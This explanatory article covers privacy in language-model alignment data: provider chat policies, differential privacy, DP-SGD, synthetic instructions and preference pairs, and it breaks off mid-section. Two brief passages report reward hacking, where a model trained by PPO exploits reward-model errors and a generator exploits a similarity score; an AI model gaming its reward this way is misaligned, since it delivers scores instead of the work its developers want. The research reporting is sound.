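# Private instruction and preference data for aligning language models, and the cost of differential privacy in federated alignment

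## User conversations as alignment data, and what differential privacy guarantees

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. After this training it can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train it further to follow instructions and give the kind of answer people prefer. They call this stage post-training or alignment. Much of the most useful data for it comes from users' questions and their judgements of the answers. The questions often contain names, medical details or business correspondence, and the judgements can reveal their opinions. Research on private alignment looks for ways to use this data while mathematically limiting what anyone can later learn about a single contribution. The limit is usually some form of differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues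 introduced in 2006.

### The data and the people who handle it

Alignment mainly uses two kinds of record. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each record pairs an instruction, or prompt, that a user types to the model with a good answer. The model trains on these records until it gives the good answers a high probability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person has marked as better. A second model, the reward model, learns from these pairs to predict how much people would like an answer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The answers in preference pairs usually come from the language model itself. Anthropic, for instance, describes a post-training process in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and human reviewers evaluate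 them.

A company that stores a user's instructions may show them to annotators, paid workers who write answers for SFT or choose between two answers for the reward model. A model trained on the instructions may then memorise them and reveal pieces of them to later users. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) separated these two risks, exposure to annotators and leakage from the trained model, and wrote that to their knowledge nobody had discussed the first before. Preventing the model from memorising instructions doesn't reduce the first risk, because the annotators have already read them.

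Yu and colleagues published example instructions from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of different models, with the identifying details masked. One user wanted a grant application for a named organisation in a named place, to raise $25,000 for a new event. Another supplied a medical report and asked for the date of service and the provider's name. A third asked for an idiomatic Italian translation of a business email that opened with the sender's name, job title and employer. The model needed these details to do the work, so the users were not exactly careless in sharing them. The researchers found at least a thousand sensitive pieces of text in about 12,000 Chatbot Arena instructions, although the dataset's publishers had already tried to remove every conversation containing personal information.

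Preference marks can also reveal private information. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that a person's choice between two answers to a politically charged or ethically sensitive prompt may expose their stance, beliefs or group membership. This holds even when the prompt and both answers are public or machine-written, as in an OpenAI dataset where the prompts are public Reddit posts and the answers are model-written summaries.

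### What providers do with chats in 2026

The leading providers train on ordinary users' chats, in most cases unless the user opts out. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues compared 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of them as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies appear to use chats for training by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chat interface because the written policies didn't address this. Business customers are typically opted out by default, so they start with the privacy that consumers have to request.

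OpenAI's current policy follows that pattern. According to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI further trains ChatGPT on users' conversations unless they opt out, and excludes business and developer data unless the customer opts in. Opting out covers only new conversations, with an exception that affects preference data. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. According to a separate help page on OpenAI's consumer services, a limited number of staff and outside service providers may read chats to improve the models unless the user has opted out. OpenAI may also send selected portions of chats to service providers for annotation.

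Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated in October 2026, is more specific about human review. Reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Some of these reviewers work for outside contractors, and Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before passing it to them. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the activity. Turning off the Keep activity setting stops Google from using future chats to improve its models, but Google still holds them for 72 hours, and human reviewers may see them for safety purposes. A user who sends feedback with the setting off also sends Google the last 24 hours of chats as context. The setting does not affect Google's use of chats to create anonymised data.

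Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users had opted in. In August 2025 it announced a move to an opt-out model. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for the Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' terms of service. Anthropic presents training as the user's choice, and its *Is my data used for model training?* lists chats whose users allow it, along with conversations flagged for safety review. It keeps consenting users' data for five years, according to *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* says that Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID before any review and limits access to a small number of people who work on training. Users can turn the setting off later, which keeps their stored chats out of future training runs, but the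 data stays in models already trained and in training already under way, according to *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*

Other companies have similar terms. Microsoft lets users of its Copilot assistant opt out of training at any time. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), amended in March 2026, offers Europeans an objection form and explains that Meta may train on private messages if someone in the chat shares them with its AI features. xAI's European terms claim a legitimate interest in training on what users submit. Companies also face some commercial pressure to retain less data, at least from business customers. China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) reports that the Beijing company Zhipu announced an option for companies and developers under which it stores neither their inputs nor their outputs after processing a request.

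### From a preference to a training signal

A preference is a bare comparison, whereas training needs a quantity to push up or down. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Let y_w stand for the answer the person preferred (the winner) and y_l for the other (the loser). Then:

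P(y_w beats y_l, given x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Developers fit a reward model by adjusting its scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

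RLHF then trains the language model to earn high rewards, minus a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. A constant β sets how heavy the penalty is. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues developed, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. They showed that one can write the reward in terms of the language model that maximises it:

r(x, y) = β log [ π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

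Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives the answer y to the prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The logarithm is the natural one. Z(x) is a normalising term that would be very hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, and the loss for one preference pair needs nothing beyond the two models' probabilities:

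L_DPO = −log σ( β log [ π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log [ π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

The loss falls as the model, relative to the reference model, raises the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one. At the start of training the two models assign the same probabilities, so the quantity inside σ is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 5, the quantity inside σ is 1 and the loss is about 0.31. The annotator's choice enters the loss only through the sign of this quantity, so the opposite choice would push the model the other way.

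### The definition of differential privacy

Account settings, filters and limits on staff access make a leak less likely, but they don't quantify the remaining risk, and filters for personal details are known to miss some. Differential privacy (DP) provides a narrower but quantified guarantee.

The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are neighbours, meaning that they differ in one unit of data. Let M be a randomised algorithm, such as a training run that adds random noise and produces a model. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs:

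Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ] + δ

Informally, anything someone observes about the finished model was almost as likely without the unit as with it. The privacy budget is ε, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The small amount by which the bound may fail is δ. The inequality has to hold in both directions because either dataset can play the part of D. The guarantee assumes nothing about the attacker, who may have the model's full weights, every other record in the dataset and unlimited computing power.

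Researchers define neighbouring datasets differently. For Yu and colleagues, two datasets are neighbours if one has a single instruction more than the other. Jiang and colleagues give the standard definition for datasets that differ in one record, then define a second relation between records that have the same prompt and answers but opposite preferences. The choice of definition affects what a given ε guarantees. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record gives only 2ε for replacing one (leaving δ aside).

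The post-processing rule helps make the definition practical. Anything computed from a differentially private output, without going back to the private data, keeps the same guarantee. A company that has trained a model with differential privacy can therefore generate any amount of text from it, give that text to annotators and train other models on it without weakening the guarantee. An attacker cannot weaken it either by analysing the output more cleverly.

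Composition describes how privacy loss adds up when the same data is used repeatedly. If one computation has budget ε₁ and a second has ε₂, releasing both results uses at most ε₁ + ε₂, and the δ values also add up. The total therefore grows each time a company retrains on the same chats. Simple addition often overestimates the loss, though. A thousand steps at ε = 0.1 each add up to 100, but a standard theorem lowers the total to about 27 if δ increases by one in a million, and the accounting methods that researchers use for model training give still tighter bounds. Composition also allows a designer to divide a budget unevenly. Yu and colleagues used ε = 5.94 to train a model and so little for a second computation on the same instructions that the total was 5.98.

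### What a value of ε permits

The privacy budget ε limits how much an attacker can learn from the model about whether a certain chat was in the training data. The attacker starts with some odds that the chat was included, meaning the probability that it was divided by the probability that it was not. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies these odds by the probability of getting this model with the chat divided by the probability of getting it without the chat. Differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε, ignoring δ. An attacker who starts at even odds can therefore reach a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

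| ε | Odds grow at most by a factor of | A belief of 50% can rise to | A belief of 1% can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 1, the attacker remains in real doubt about whether the chat is in the dataset. At ε = 8, an attacker who initially thought there was a 1% chance that the chat was present could become nearly certain of it. These are upper limits for the worst possible dataset and the strongest possible attacker. Real attacks may fall far short of them, so training with ε = 8 may leak very little, but the privacy budget doesn't guarantee this.

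Differential privacy limits how much any one unit of data can affect a model, but it does not stop the model from learning what many records have in common. If hundreds of a firm's employees ask a chatbot about redundancy pay, a model trained on those chats may learn that the firm is laying people off, and it would have learned this even if any one chat had been left out.

By convention, δ should be well below 1/N, where N is the number of records. To see why, consider an algorithm that publishes each record in full with probability δ and reveals nothing about the others. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0, the strictest possible budget, because each record changes the output with a probability of only δ. But it publishes Nδ records on average, so if δ equals 1/N, it exposes one person in a typical run. Yu and colleagues had 180,000 training instructions and set δ to 5 × 10⁻⁷, about a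 tenth of 1/N, so even this algorithm would publish only 0.09 records on average. Sensible algorithms do not fail in this all-or-nothing way, but the definition alone does not rule it out, so δ must be small enough to make it unlikely.

### Randomised response

The simplest private algorithm is older than the definition. Survey researchers devised randomised response so that people could answer embarrassing questions honestly. Take a single yes/no question, for instance whether a person preferred the first of two answers. The person gives the true reply with probability p and the opposite one with probability 1 − p, and nobody else learns which of the two happened. If

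p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

then a recorded "yes" is exactly e^ε times as likely from someone whose true reply is yes as from someone whose true reply is no. The procedure satisfies the definition with budget ε and with δ = 0. At ε = 1 people tell the truth 73% of the time, at ε = 3 they do so 95% of the time, and at ε = 8 they lie about once in 3,000 replies.

The total remains informative even though any one reply is deniable. Suppose that 600 out of 1,000 people prefer the first answer and that each replies with ε = 1. On average, 439 of the 600 will truthfully report yes and 108 of the other 400 will falsely report yes, so the survey records about 546 yes replies. Because the analyst knows p, the probability of a truthful reply, they can correct for the false ones. If q is the recorded share of yes replies, the estimate of the true share is (q − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1), which is 0.60 here. The randomness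 makes this estimate less precise. With 1,000 people, it is typically off by about three percentage points at ε = 1 and by less than one at ε = 3.

This correction works for a simple count. Training a language model on flipped preferences is harder, because a flipped pair pushes the model in the wrong direction. Jiang and colleagues note that random flipping biases DPO unless the method corrects for it.

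### One step of private training

Text contains too much information to be protected by coin flips, so the standard tool for training on it privately is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent. In ordinary training, the computer takes a batch of records and calculates a gradient for each one (a list of numbers showing how to change every parameter of the model to reduce the loss on that record). It then averages the gradients and adjusts the parameters accordingly. An unusual record can have a very large gradient, so a single person's text can have a detectable effect on the model. DP-SGD limits each record's influence and then adds noise to hide what remains.

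For example, a step goes as follows for a model with two parameters and a batch of three records whose gradients are (3, 4), (0.3, 0.4) and (0, −2).

1. Clip. The developer has fixed a maximum length C, here 1. The first gradient has length 5, so the algorithm scales it down to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5 and stays as it is. The third shrinks to (0, −1).
2. Sum. The clipped gradients add up to (0.9, 0.2). Adding or removing any single record could move this sum by a distance of at most 1.
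3. Add noise. The algorithm draws a random number from a bell curve for each parameter. The spread of the curve is C times the noise multiplier, which is the setting that governs privacy. With a noise multiplier of 1, a draw might be (−0.4, 0.7), which makes the sum (0.5, 0.9).
4. Average. Dividing by the batch size of 3 gives (0.17, 0.30), and the optimiser updates the model with that.

Without clipping or noise, the average would have been (1.1, 0.8), so the private step is a poor approximation of the non-private one. Part of the error comes from clipping, which cut the first record to a fifth of its size. The rest comes from noise, and a larger batch removes most of it. With 3,000 similar records instead of three, the clipped sum would be around (900, 200) but the noise would stay the same size, so the error it adds to the average would shrink to a few ten-thousandths. Private training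 therefore works better with very large batches, and so with large datasets.

A training run repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times, and the privacy loss adds up under composition. Picking each batch at random reduces the loss, because a record that is absent from a batch cannot leak through that step. A program called a privacy accountant takes the noise multiplier, the share of the data in each batch, the number of steps and the chosen δ, and returns the ε for the whole run. DP-SGD needs a δ above zero because its bell-curve noise cannot meet the definition with δ = 0. Yu and colleagues used a variant, DP-Adam, which feeds the same noisy gradient into the Adam optimiser. By the post-processing rule, the guarantee stays the same.

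### Privacy units and federated learning

An ε means little unless we know the privacy unit, which is whatever may differ between two neighbouring datasets. Work on alignment uses three such units.

- One record. The guarantee hides whether a particular instruction or preference pair was in the data. Yu and colleagues use this unit, with each instruction counting as one record.
- One preference label. The guarantee hides which of two answers a person preferred and treats the prompt and the answers as already known to the attacker. Jiang and colleagues call this preference privacy.
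- One person. The guarantee hides everything that a user or annotator contributed, whether that is one chat or a thousand. Neighbouring datasets differ by that person's entire collection of records.

The same ε promises different things under each of these, and researchers disagree about which unit alignment needs.

The discussion so far assumes that a company has the data in one place. *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own data protection authority, describes federated learning as a way for several devices or organisations, called clients, to train a shared model together while each keeps its raw data. In every round, a coordinator sends the current model to a group of clients, called the cohort. Each client in the cohort trains the model on its own data and returns only the change in the parameters. The coordinator then averages these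 changes into a new shared model.

The changes that clients return depend on their data and can reveal something about it, so keeping the data at home does not by itself provide differential privacy. Differential privacy is easy to add, because the DP-SGD step works for clients much as it does for records. It clips each client's whole change to a fixed length, sums the changes over the cohort, adds noise and averages. The unit of privacy is then everything one client holds, which is one person's data if the client is a phone and very many people's data if it is a hospital.

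## Replacing users' instructions with synthetic ones

Yu and colleagues argue that if a company runs DP-SGD directly on its users' chats, the protection comes too late, because annotators have to read the real instructions before training can start.

Yu and colleagues argue that removing personal details first does not solve the problem. If people remove the details, they also read the private text. Automatic tools miss some details. In one test the paper cites, GPT-4 failed to find all the personal information in more than 20% of the documents. Even a text with no names can identify its author to someone who knows other facts about them.

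One proposal is for the company to train a generator on users' real instructions with differential privacy, then give annotators only the new instructions it writes. By the post-processing rule, the same guarantee covers the annotators' answers and any model trained on them. The company's computers still process the real instructions, so the method protects users from annotators and later users of the model, but not from the company.

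### Training the generator

Yu and colleagues used LMSYS-Chat-1M as their private data. It is a published collection of a million conversations that people had with various chatbots between April and August 2023. They kept the first instruction of each English conversation, then removed duplicates, near-duplicates, and conversations with inappropriate content or redacted names. About 200,000 instructions remained, and they used 180,000 of them as the training set.

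The generator was the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model that Meta released in early 2023. Its original training data predates the chats, so it could not have included them. Yu and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters, here 13.1 million. With a clipping length of 0.5, a noise multiplier of 0.81, batches of 4,096 instructions and ten passes over the data (about 440 steps), the privacy accountant gave ε = 5.94. A second generator, trained with a noise multiplier of 1.11, had ε = 2.86. They then sampled a million instructions from each generator, which does not increase ε.

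Private training affected the length of the synthetic instructions. Long instructions tend to have larger gradients than short ones, so clipping shrinks their gradients more, and a low clipping threshold taught the generator to write instructions that were too short. A high threshold added more noise, so the value of 0.5 was a compromise. Some of the million synthetic instructions were also meaningless, such as strings of disconnected Thai words or a bare "##", and the mix of topics differed from that of the real users. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) later measured the length, lexical diversity and grammar of text from several privately trained models and found that quality declined.

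### Redrawing the samples to match real demand

The second stage corrects the mix by discarding samples.

1. An embedding model turns every instruction, real or synthetic, into a list of numbers, so that instructions with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. A standard clustering algorithm sorts the million synthetic instructions into 1,000 clusters. It uses no real data, so this step is free.
3. Each of the 180,000 real instructions casts one vote for the cluster whose centre is nearest to it.
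4. The algorithm adds a random number to each cluster's vote count, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.
5. It draws synthetic instructions at random from each cluster in proportion to the noisy count. A cluster whose noisy count is negative contributes nothing.

The researchers wanted 180,000 synthetic instructions, one for each vote, so a cluster with a noisy count of 180 supplies about 180 of them. The cluster with the most votes contained requests for Python code, and the one with the fewest contained junk. Filling every cluster's quota took about 574,000 initial samples at ε ≈ 6 and 743,000 at ε ≈ 3, where the noisier generator produced fewer usable instructions.

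More clusters let the algorithm match the real mix more finely, but they also make the noise matter more. With 1,000 clusters, the average count is 180, so noise of 10 is an error of about 6%. With 2,000 clusters, the average count drops to 90. The noise stays at 10, because one instruction still changes one count by one, so the error rises to 11%. Yu and colleagues tried between 100 and 2,000 clusters and found that more clusters helped at first, before the match stopped improving or got worse.

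A topic with only five votes is preserved much less reliably. The noise is typically twice as large as the count, and there is a 31% chance that the noisy count is zero or below and the topic disappears. A cluster that no real user voted for has a 50% chance of a positive count and ends up with about four instructions on average, so the noisy counts barely distinguish the two. A rare topic may also lack its own cluster, since the clusters come from what the generator wrote. If the generator never produced a question about beekeeping law, for example, the five real questions about it count as votes for the nearest cluster, and the redraw selects more of that cluster's usual instructions.

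This stage raises the total privacy budget only from 5.94 to 5.98. It uses the real data once, with noise ten times the largest influence that one instruction can have on the counts. In training, the noise was only 0.81 times the largest influence, and the algorithm used the data about 440 times. The noisy histogram alone would have an ε of about 0.4. Adding this to 5.94 would give about 6.3, but the privacy loss from repeated releases with bell-curve noise adds up more slowly than that. The quantity that adds up is roughly the square of the ratio of influence to noise. This is (1/10)², or 0.01, for the histogram and about 1.3 for the whole training run, so the histogram adds less than 1% to the training total.

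### What MAUVE measures

To check whether the redrawn instructions resembled the real ones, Yu and colleagues used MAUVE, a common measure of the gap between two collections of text. It sorts both collections into the same bins, for instance clusters of embeddings, and compares the share of texts in each bin. Let P be the shares for the real texts and Q those for the synthetic ones. For every λ between 0 and 1, MAUVE forms the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and computes two numbers:

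exp( −c · KL(Q ‖ R) ) and exp( −c · KL(P ‖ R) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and c is a constant that spreads the scores out. As λ varies, the two numbers trace a curve, and the score is the area under it. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with little in common score close to 0. Changing c changes the scores, so only scores computed with the same set-up are comparable.

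| Instructions compared with the real ones | MAUVE on embeddings | MAUVE on single words |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN (public) | 0.124 | 0.191 |
| Synthetic, ε = 2.86, before redrawing | 0.893 | 0.932 |
| Synthetic, ε = 2.91, after redrawing | 0.967 | 0.958 |
| Synthetic, ε = 5.94, before redrawing | 0.912 | 0.942 |
| Synthetic, ε = 5.98, after redrawing | 0.975 | 0.961 |
| Synthetic, no privacy, after redrawing | 0.999 | 0.989 |

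FLAN is a public collection of classic language-processing tasks written as instructions. The redrawn set at ε = 2.91 matches the real instructions better than the samples that were not redrawn at ε = 5.94, so redrawing improved the match more than doubling the privacy budget did.

Part of this gain is built in, because the redraw matches a histogram of embedding clusters and the embedding version of MAUVE compares such histograms, using the same family of embedding models. The single-word version is a fairer test, and it improved less. Later work also casts doubt on the measure. On abstracts of medical papers from PubMed, Yu and colleagues had raised MAUVE from 0.594 to 0.811 by redrawing, at a budget of about 4. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs*, applied the same redraw to PubMed abstracts from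 smaller generators and trained small models on the result. At budgets from 1 to 4, the redraw raised the models' accuracy at predicting the next word of real abstracts by at most one percentage point, and in a few cases slightly lowered it.

Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), in *ContinuousBench*, found a much wider gap between how closely synthetic text resembles the original and how much of its content it keeps. They wrote a corpus about invented creatures, so that no model could have learned the facts beforehand, and repeated each tested fact in about 200 records. They trained a generator on the corpus and used it to produce synthetic text. They then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on that text and tested it on the facts. Without privacy, the synthetic text had a MAUVE score of 0.83 and the model answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. At ε = 10, MAUVE fell only to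 0.73, but the model answered just 3.86% correctly. Even at ε = 100, it answered only 13.7% correctly. One explanation they offer is that the model gives names and numbers low probability, so they produce large gradients, which clipping then shrinks.

This is less damaging for synthetic instructions than it would be for synthetic clinical notes, because an instruction has to pose a realistic task, and whoever answers it can supply the facts. But it does make a MAUVE score of 0.975 a poor guide to whether the instructions are useful for training.

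### Results in supervised fine-tuning

Yu and colleagues ran a more direct test by training assistants on the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote an answer to each instruction, and the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the pairs. GPT-4 then compared the fine-tuned model's answers to 800 held-out real instructions with those of a baseline, the same LLaMA model trained on FLAN instructions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the answer from the model under test.

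| Training instructions | ε | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN (the baseline itself) | none | 50% |
| Real, ordinary training | none | 68.9% |
| Real, private training | 5.94 | 60.7% |
| Synthetic, before redrawing | 5.94 | 62.7% |
| Synthetic, after redrawing | 2.91 | 65.6% |
| Synthetic, after redrawing | 5.98 | 67.8% |

Redrawing raised the win rate by about five points, bringing the private model to within 1.1 points of the one trained on real instructions without privacy protection. With 300,000 synthetic instructions instead of 180,000, the win rate was 68.1%. The stricter privacy budget of ε = 2.91 lowered the win rate by 2.2 points, which seems worthwhile for the added protection. If an attacker starts with a 1% belief that a certain instruction was in the data, the guarantee allows that belief to rise to 80% at ε = 5.98, but only to 16% at ε = 2.91.

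Private training on the real data did worse than training on even the raw synthetic instructions at the same privacy budget. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because of the answers. An answer to a private instruction is itself private, so training on real pairs needs noise for both parts, and the answers are typically much longer than the instructions. The synthetic method uses its whole privacy budget on the instructions. GPT-3.5 then answers them, and the assistant trains on the pairs without noise.

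If that explanation is right, the advantage depends on having a good source of answers outside the private data. At a hospital whose doctors have written careful replies to patients, the method would not use those replies, because the generator learns only the questions.

Using GPT-3.5 also weakens the link between the experiment and the argument for synthetic instructions. Yu and colleagues chose it because human annotation is slow and expensive, whereas GPT-3.5 answered 100,000 instructions in about 12 hours for $80. No human annotators took part, so the experiment did not test how well people can answer synthetic instructions. A company that is content with machine-written answers could also have its own model answer the real instructions without showing them to anyone. Synthetic instructions would then not be needed to keep users' instructions from annotators, and the case for them would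 rest on the higher win rate at a given privacy budget. Exposure to annotators remains a problem where people still read chats, as Google's reviewers do when they suggest better answers.

### What the users' own instructions added

Synthesising instructions under differential privacy takes a lot of work, but the synthetic instructions were clearly better for training than the public ones in FLAN. On the held-back test, the model trained on real instructions scored almost 19 points higher than the one trained on FLAN, and even the weakest private method scored more than 10 points higher. The result was similar on AlpacaEval, which uses 805 instructions from public test sets to compare each model with an older OpenAI model. The FLAN model won 63.9% of comparisons, the private synthetic one 71.6% and the one trained on real instructions 74.2%.

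But FLAN is a weak baseline, because it consists of exercises such as classifying a sentence or answering a question about a passage, and few people type those into a chatbot. A stronger baseline is Vicuna, which is also a version of LLaMA, trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to publish on a website. The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna had a win rate of 64.1% on the held-back instructions, 3.7 points below the private synthetic model. On AlpacaEval its win rate was 76.8%, higher than that of any 7-billion-parameter model Yu and colleagues trained, including the one trained on real instructions.

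Vicuna learned from whole conversations and from a different quantity of data, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it suggests that private instructions add much less to conversations people volunteered than to FLAN, and that the gain is mostly on requests like those of the company's own users. The redraw shows the same pattern, adding five points on the held-back instructions but only 1.4 on AlpacaEval. This is expected, since the redraw copies the topic mix of one website.

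### Reinforcement learning with a public reward model

Yu and colleagues also tested the synthetic instructions in RLHF. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter Microsoft model that others had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Over 300,000 instructions, the reward and win rate changed in almost the same way with private synthetic instructions as with real ones, while FLAN instructions gave worse results. Late in training on either real or private synthetic instructions, the reward kept rising while the win rate fell, because the model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model.

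The experiment used an existing reward model that its developers had trained on public preference data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model should ideally be trained privately on people's judgements on real or synthetic user instructions, and say that cost prevented this. The experiment therefore shows that synthetic instructions are good enough for training against a given reward model. It does not show whether a reward model based on annotators' judgements on synthetic instructions alone would suit real users. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, synthesise whole preference pairs rather than instructions alone.

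### Successors, from single instructions to whole conversations

LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and Phi-1.5 are models from 2023, now several generations old. A stronger starting model may already handle most of what users ask, so the win rates above are a poor guide to what a company would gain today. Still, the general approach has caught on. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, 2025) surveys private synthetic data for text, images and tables, and covers the whole system that produces it, from handling the sensitive data to testing for leaks.

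Tan and colleagues decide how many texts they want on each topic before generating any, rather than writing a million instructions and discarding most of them. They derive 1,300 topics from Wikipedia, which uses no privacy budget, and make a noisy count of the private texts on each one. Their generator has only 140 million parameters, about a hundredth of the size of the LLaMA generator, and is trained with differential privacy to write a text from ten topic keywords. They then give it keywords in proportion to the noisy counts. On PubMed at ε = 1, small models trained on its output predicted 34.5% of next words correctly, compared with 27.6% for those trained on the output of a small GPT-2 generator with the redraw. On the Chatbot Arena instructions, as on PubMed, its lead over earlier methods was larger at ε = 1 than at ε = 4. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) goes further. It describes each private text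 by a row of attributes in a table, synthesises new rows privately, and has a privately trained generator write a text for each row. It reports MAUVE scores 20% above earlier work, though the reservations about MAUVE apply here too.

*DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) synthesises whole conversations with a generator that never reads the private text. The paper uses WildChat, a public collection of chats between users and ChatGPT that average about 2,800 tokens (words or pieces of words). The generator writes a batch of synthetic conversations from public prompts. Inside the data owner's systems, a program measures how similar each one is to every private conversation, caps the similarities, sums them and adds noise. Only the noisy score leaves those systems, and the generator is trained on it by reinforcement learning. GPT-4o also scores whether the text follows its prompt, because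 a generator trained on similarity alone learns to exploit the similarity measure. In a related design, an alternative to on-device training, users' own devices compute the similarity scores.

At ε = 1, a GPT-2 model trained on 2,000 of these synthetic conversations predicted 45.0% of the tokens in real ones. Accuracy was 33.0% when the synthetic conversations came from the same generator before it was trained. Training GPT-2 privately on 2,000 real conversations gave 47.1%, so keeping the generator away from the private text lowered accuracy by about two points. The synthetic conversations resembled the real ones more closely on average than those from an earlier method, but as a collection they were further from the real distribution, possibly because they were less varied. Xu and colleagues did not test whether an assistant trained on them gives better answers. The win rates of Yu and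 colleagues are older but remain the more direct evidence on instruction-following.

### Rare requests

The five-vote topic is an extreme case, but later experiments found losses in much more common content. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) tested synthetic medical records as a database for a language model to search. At ε = 10, the system failed on diseases that appeared in 30 documents or fewer. The paper considers this acceptable because a system that reliably answered questions about these diseases would reveal that the rare patients exist. In the news articles that Liu and colleagues tested, private synthetic text improved on an untrained model only for facts supported by about 600 articles.

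How much this matters depends on how many requests are rare, and most chatbot requests seem to be. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) defines a text as infrequent if it has fewer than 100 close neighbours in the dataset. By this definition, about 70% of the queries in LMSYS-Chat-1M are infrequent. The paper's method deliberately excludes them so that no synthetic text is close to an unusual user's words. At ε = 8, before any paraphrasing, its output included text close to 83% of the frequent queries but only 26% of all queries. Removing the noise raised the second figure only to 28%, so the exclusion came almost entirely from the method's design. The 70% figure depends on how close a neighbour has to be to count. Yu and colleagues sort instructions into broader groups, which keeps more of the unusual ones.

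Differential privacy is meant to cause some of this loss, but its definition doesn't require losing a request that several hundred people have made. Liu and colleagues argue that a method has not meaningfully preserved the data if it cannot recover information from hundreds of independent records. On that view, the loss is a fault of current methods. The lost requests are ones a company has good reason to collect, since a model is more likely to handle common requests well already.

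### One instruction as the unit

The guarantee covers one instruction. If a user sent five instructions about the same illness, the limit on what the synthetic data may reveal about all five together is five times as high, so ε = 5.98 becomes about 30, which is practically no guarantee. It is not unusual for users to send several instructions. The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from about 210,000 internet addresses, as Bao and colleagues note, or nearly five per address.

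Yu and colleagues removed many repeated instructions before training, including more than 16,000 that followed two templates about the chemical industry and may well have come from a single source. They found these by reading through the remaining instructions, which was harmless because the dataset was already public. A company that cleaned its users' chats the same way would show real instructions to its staff before training the private generator on any of them.

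## Generating synthetic preference pairs from private comparisons

Synthetic instructions replace what users type, but a company that wants to train on people's judgements still needs preference pairs. Gao and Yang propose DPPrefSyn, an algorithm that learns people's preferences from private pairs and uses them to label machine-written answers to public prompts. The result is an ordinary preference dataset that contains no text from the private one.

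### Covering the whole record

Gao and Yang object that earlier methods protect only part of a preference pair. Yu and colleagues protect the instruction, while other methods protect only the annotator's choice, so an attacker may still learn something from the unprotected part. DPPrefSyn's privacy guarantee covers the whole record, which consists of the prompt, both answers and the judgement.

They also argue that a company can reuse synthetic data without further privacy loss. Privately fine-tuning three models on the same comparisons at ε = 4 each can use a total budget of up to 12, whereas a synthetic dataset made at ε = 4 stays at 4 however many models train on it. The company can also switch from DPO to a newer training method without using the private data again.

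DPPrefSyn does not prevent annotators from reading private instructions, because someone has to compare answers to the real prompts before the algorithm can start. It is better suited to comparisons that users make themselves, for instance by clicking the better of two answers.

### From comparisons to reward models

The algorithm joins the prompt to each of its two answers and passes both texts through a public embedding model, which turns each into a list of 1,024 numbers, ψ(x, y). It then subtracts the list for the rejected answer from the list for the preferred one:

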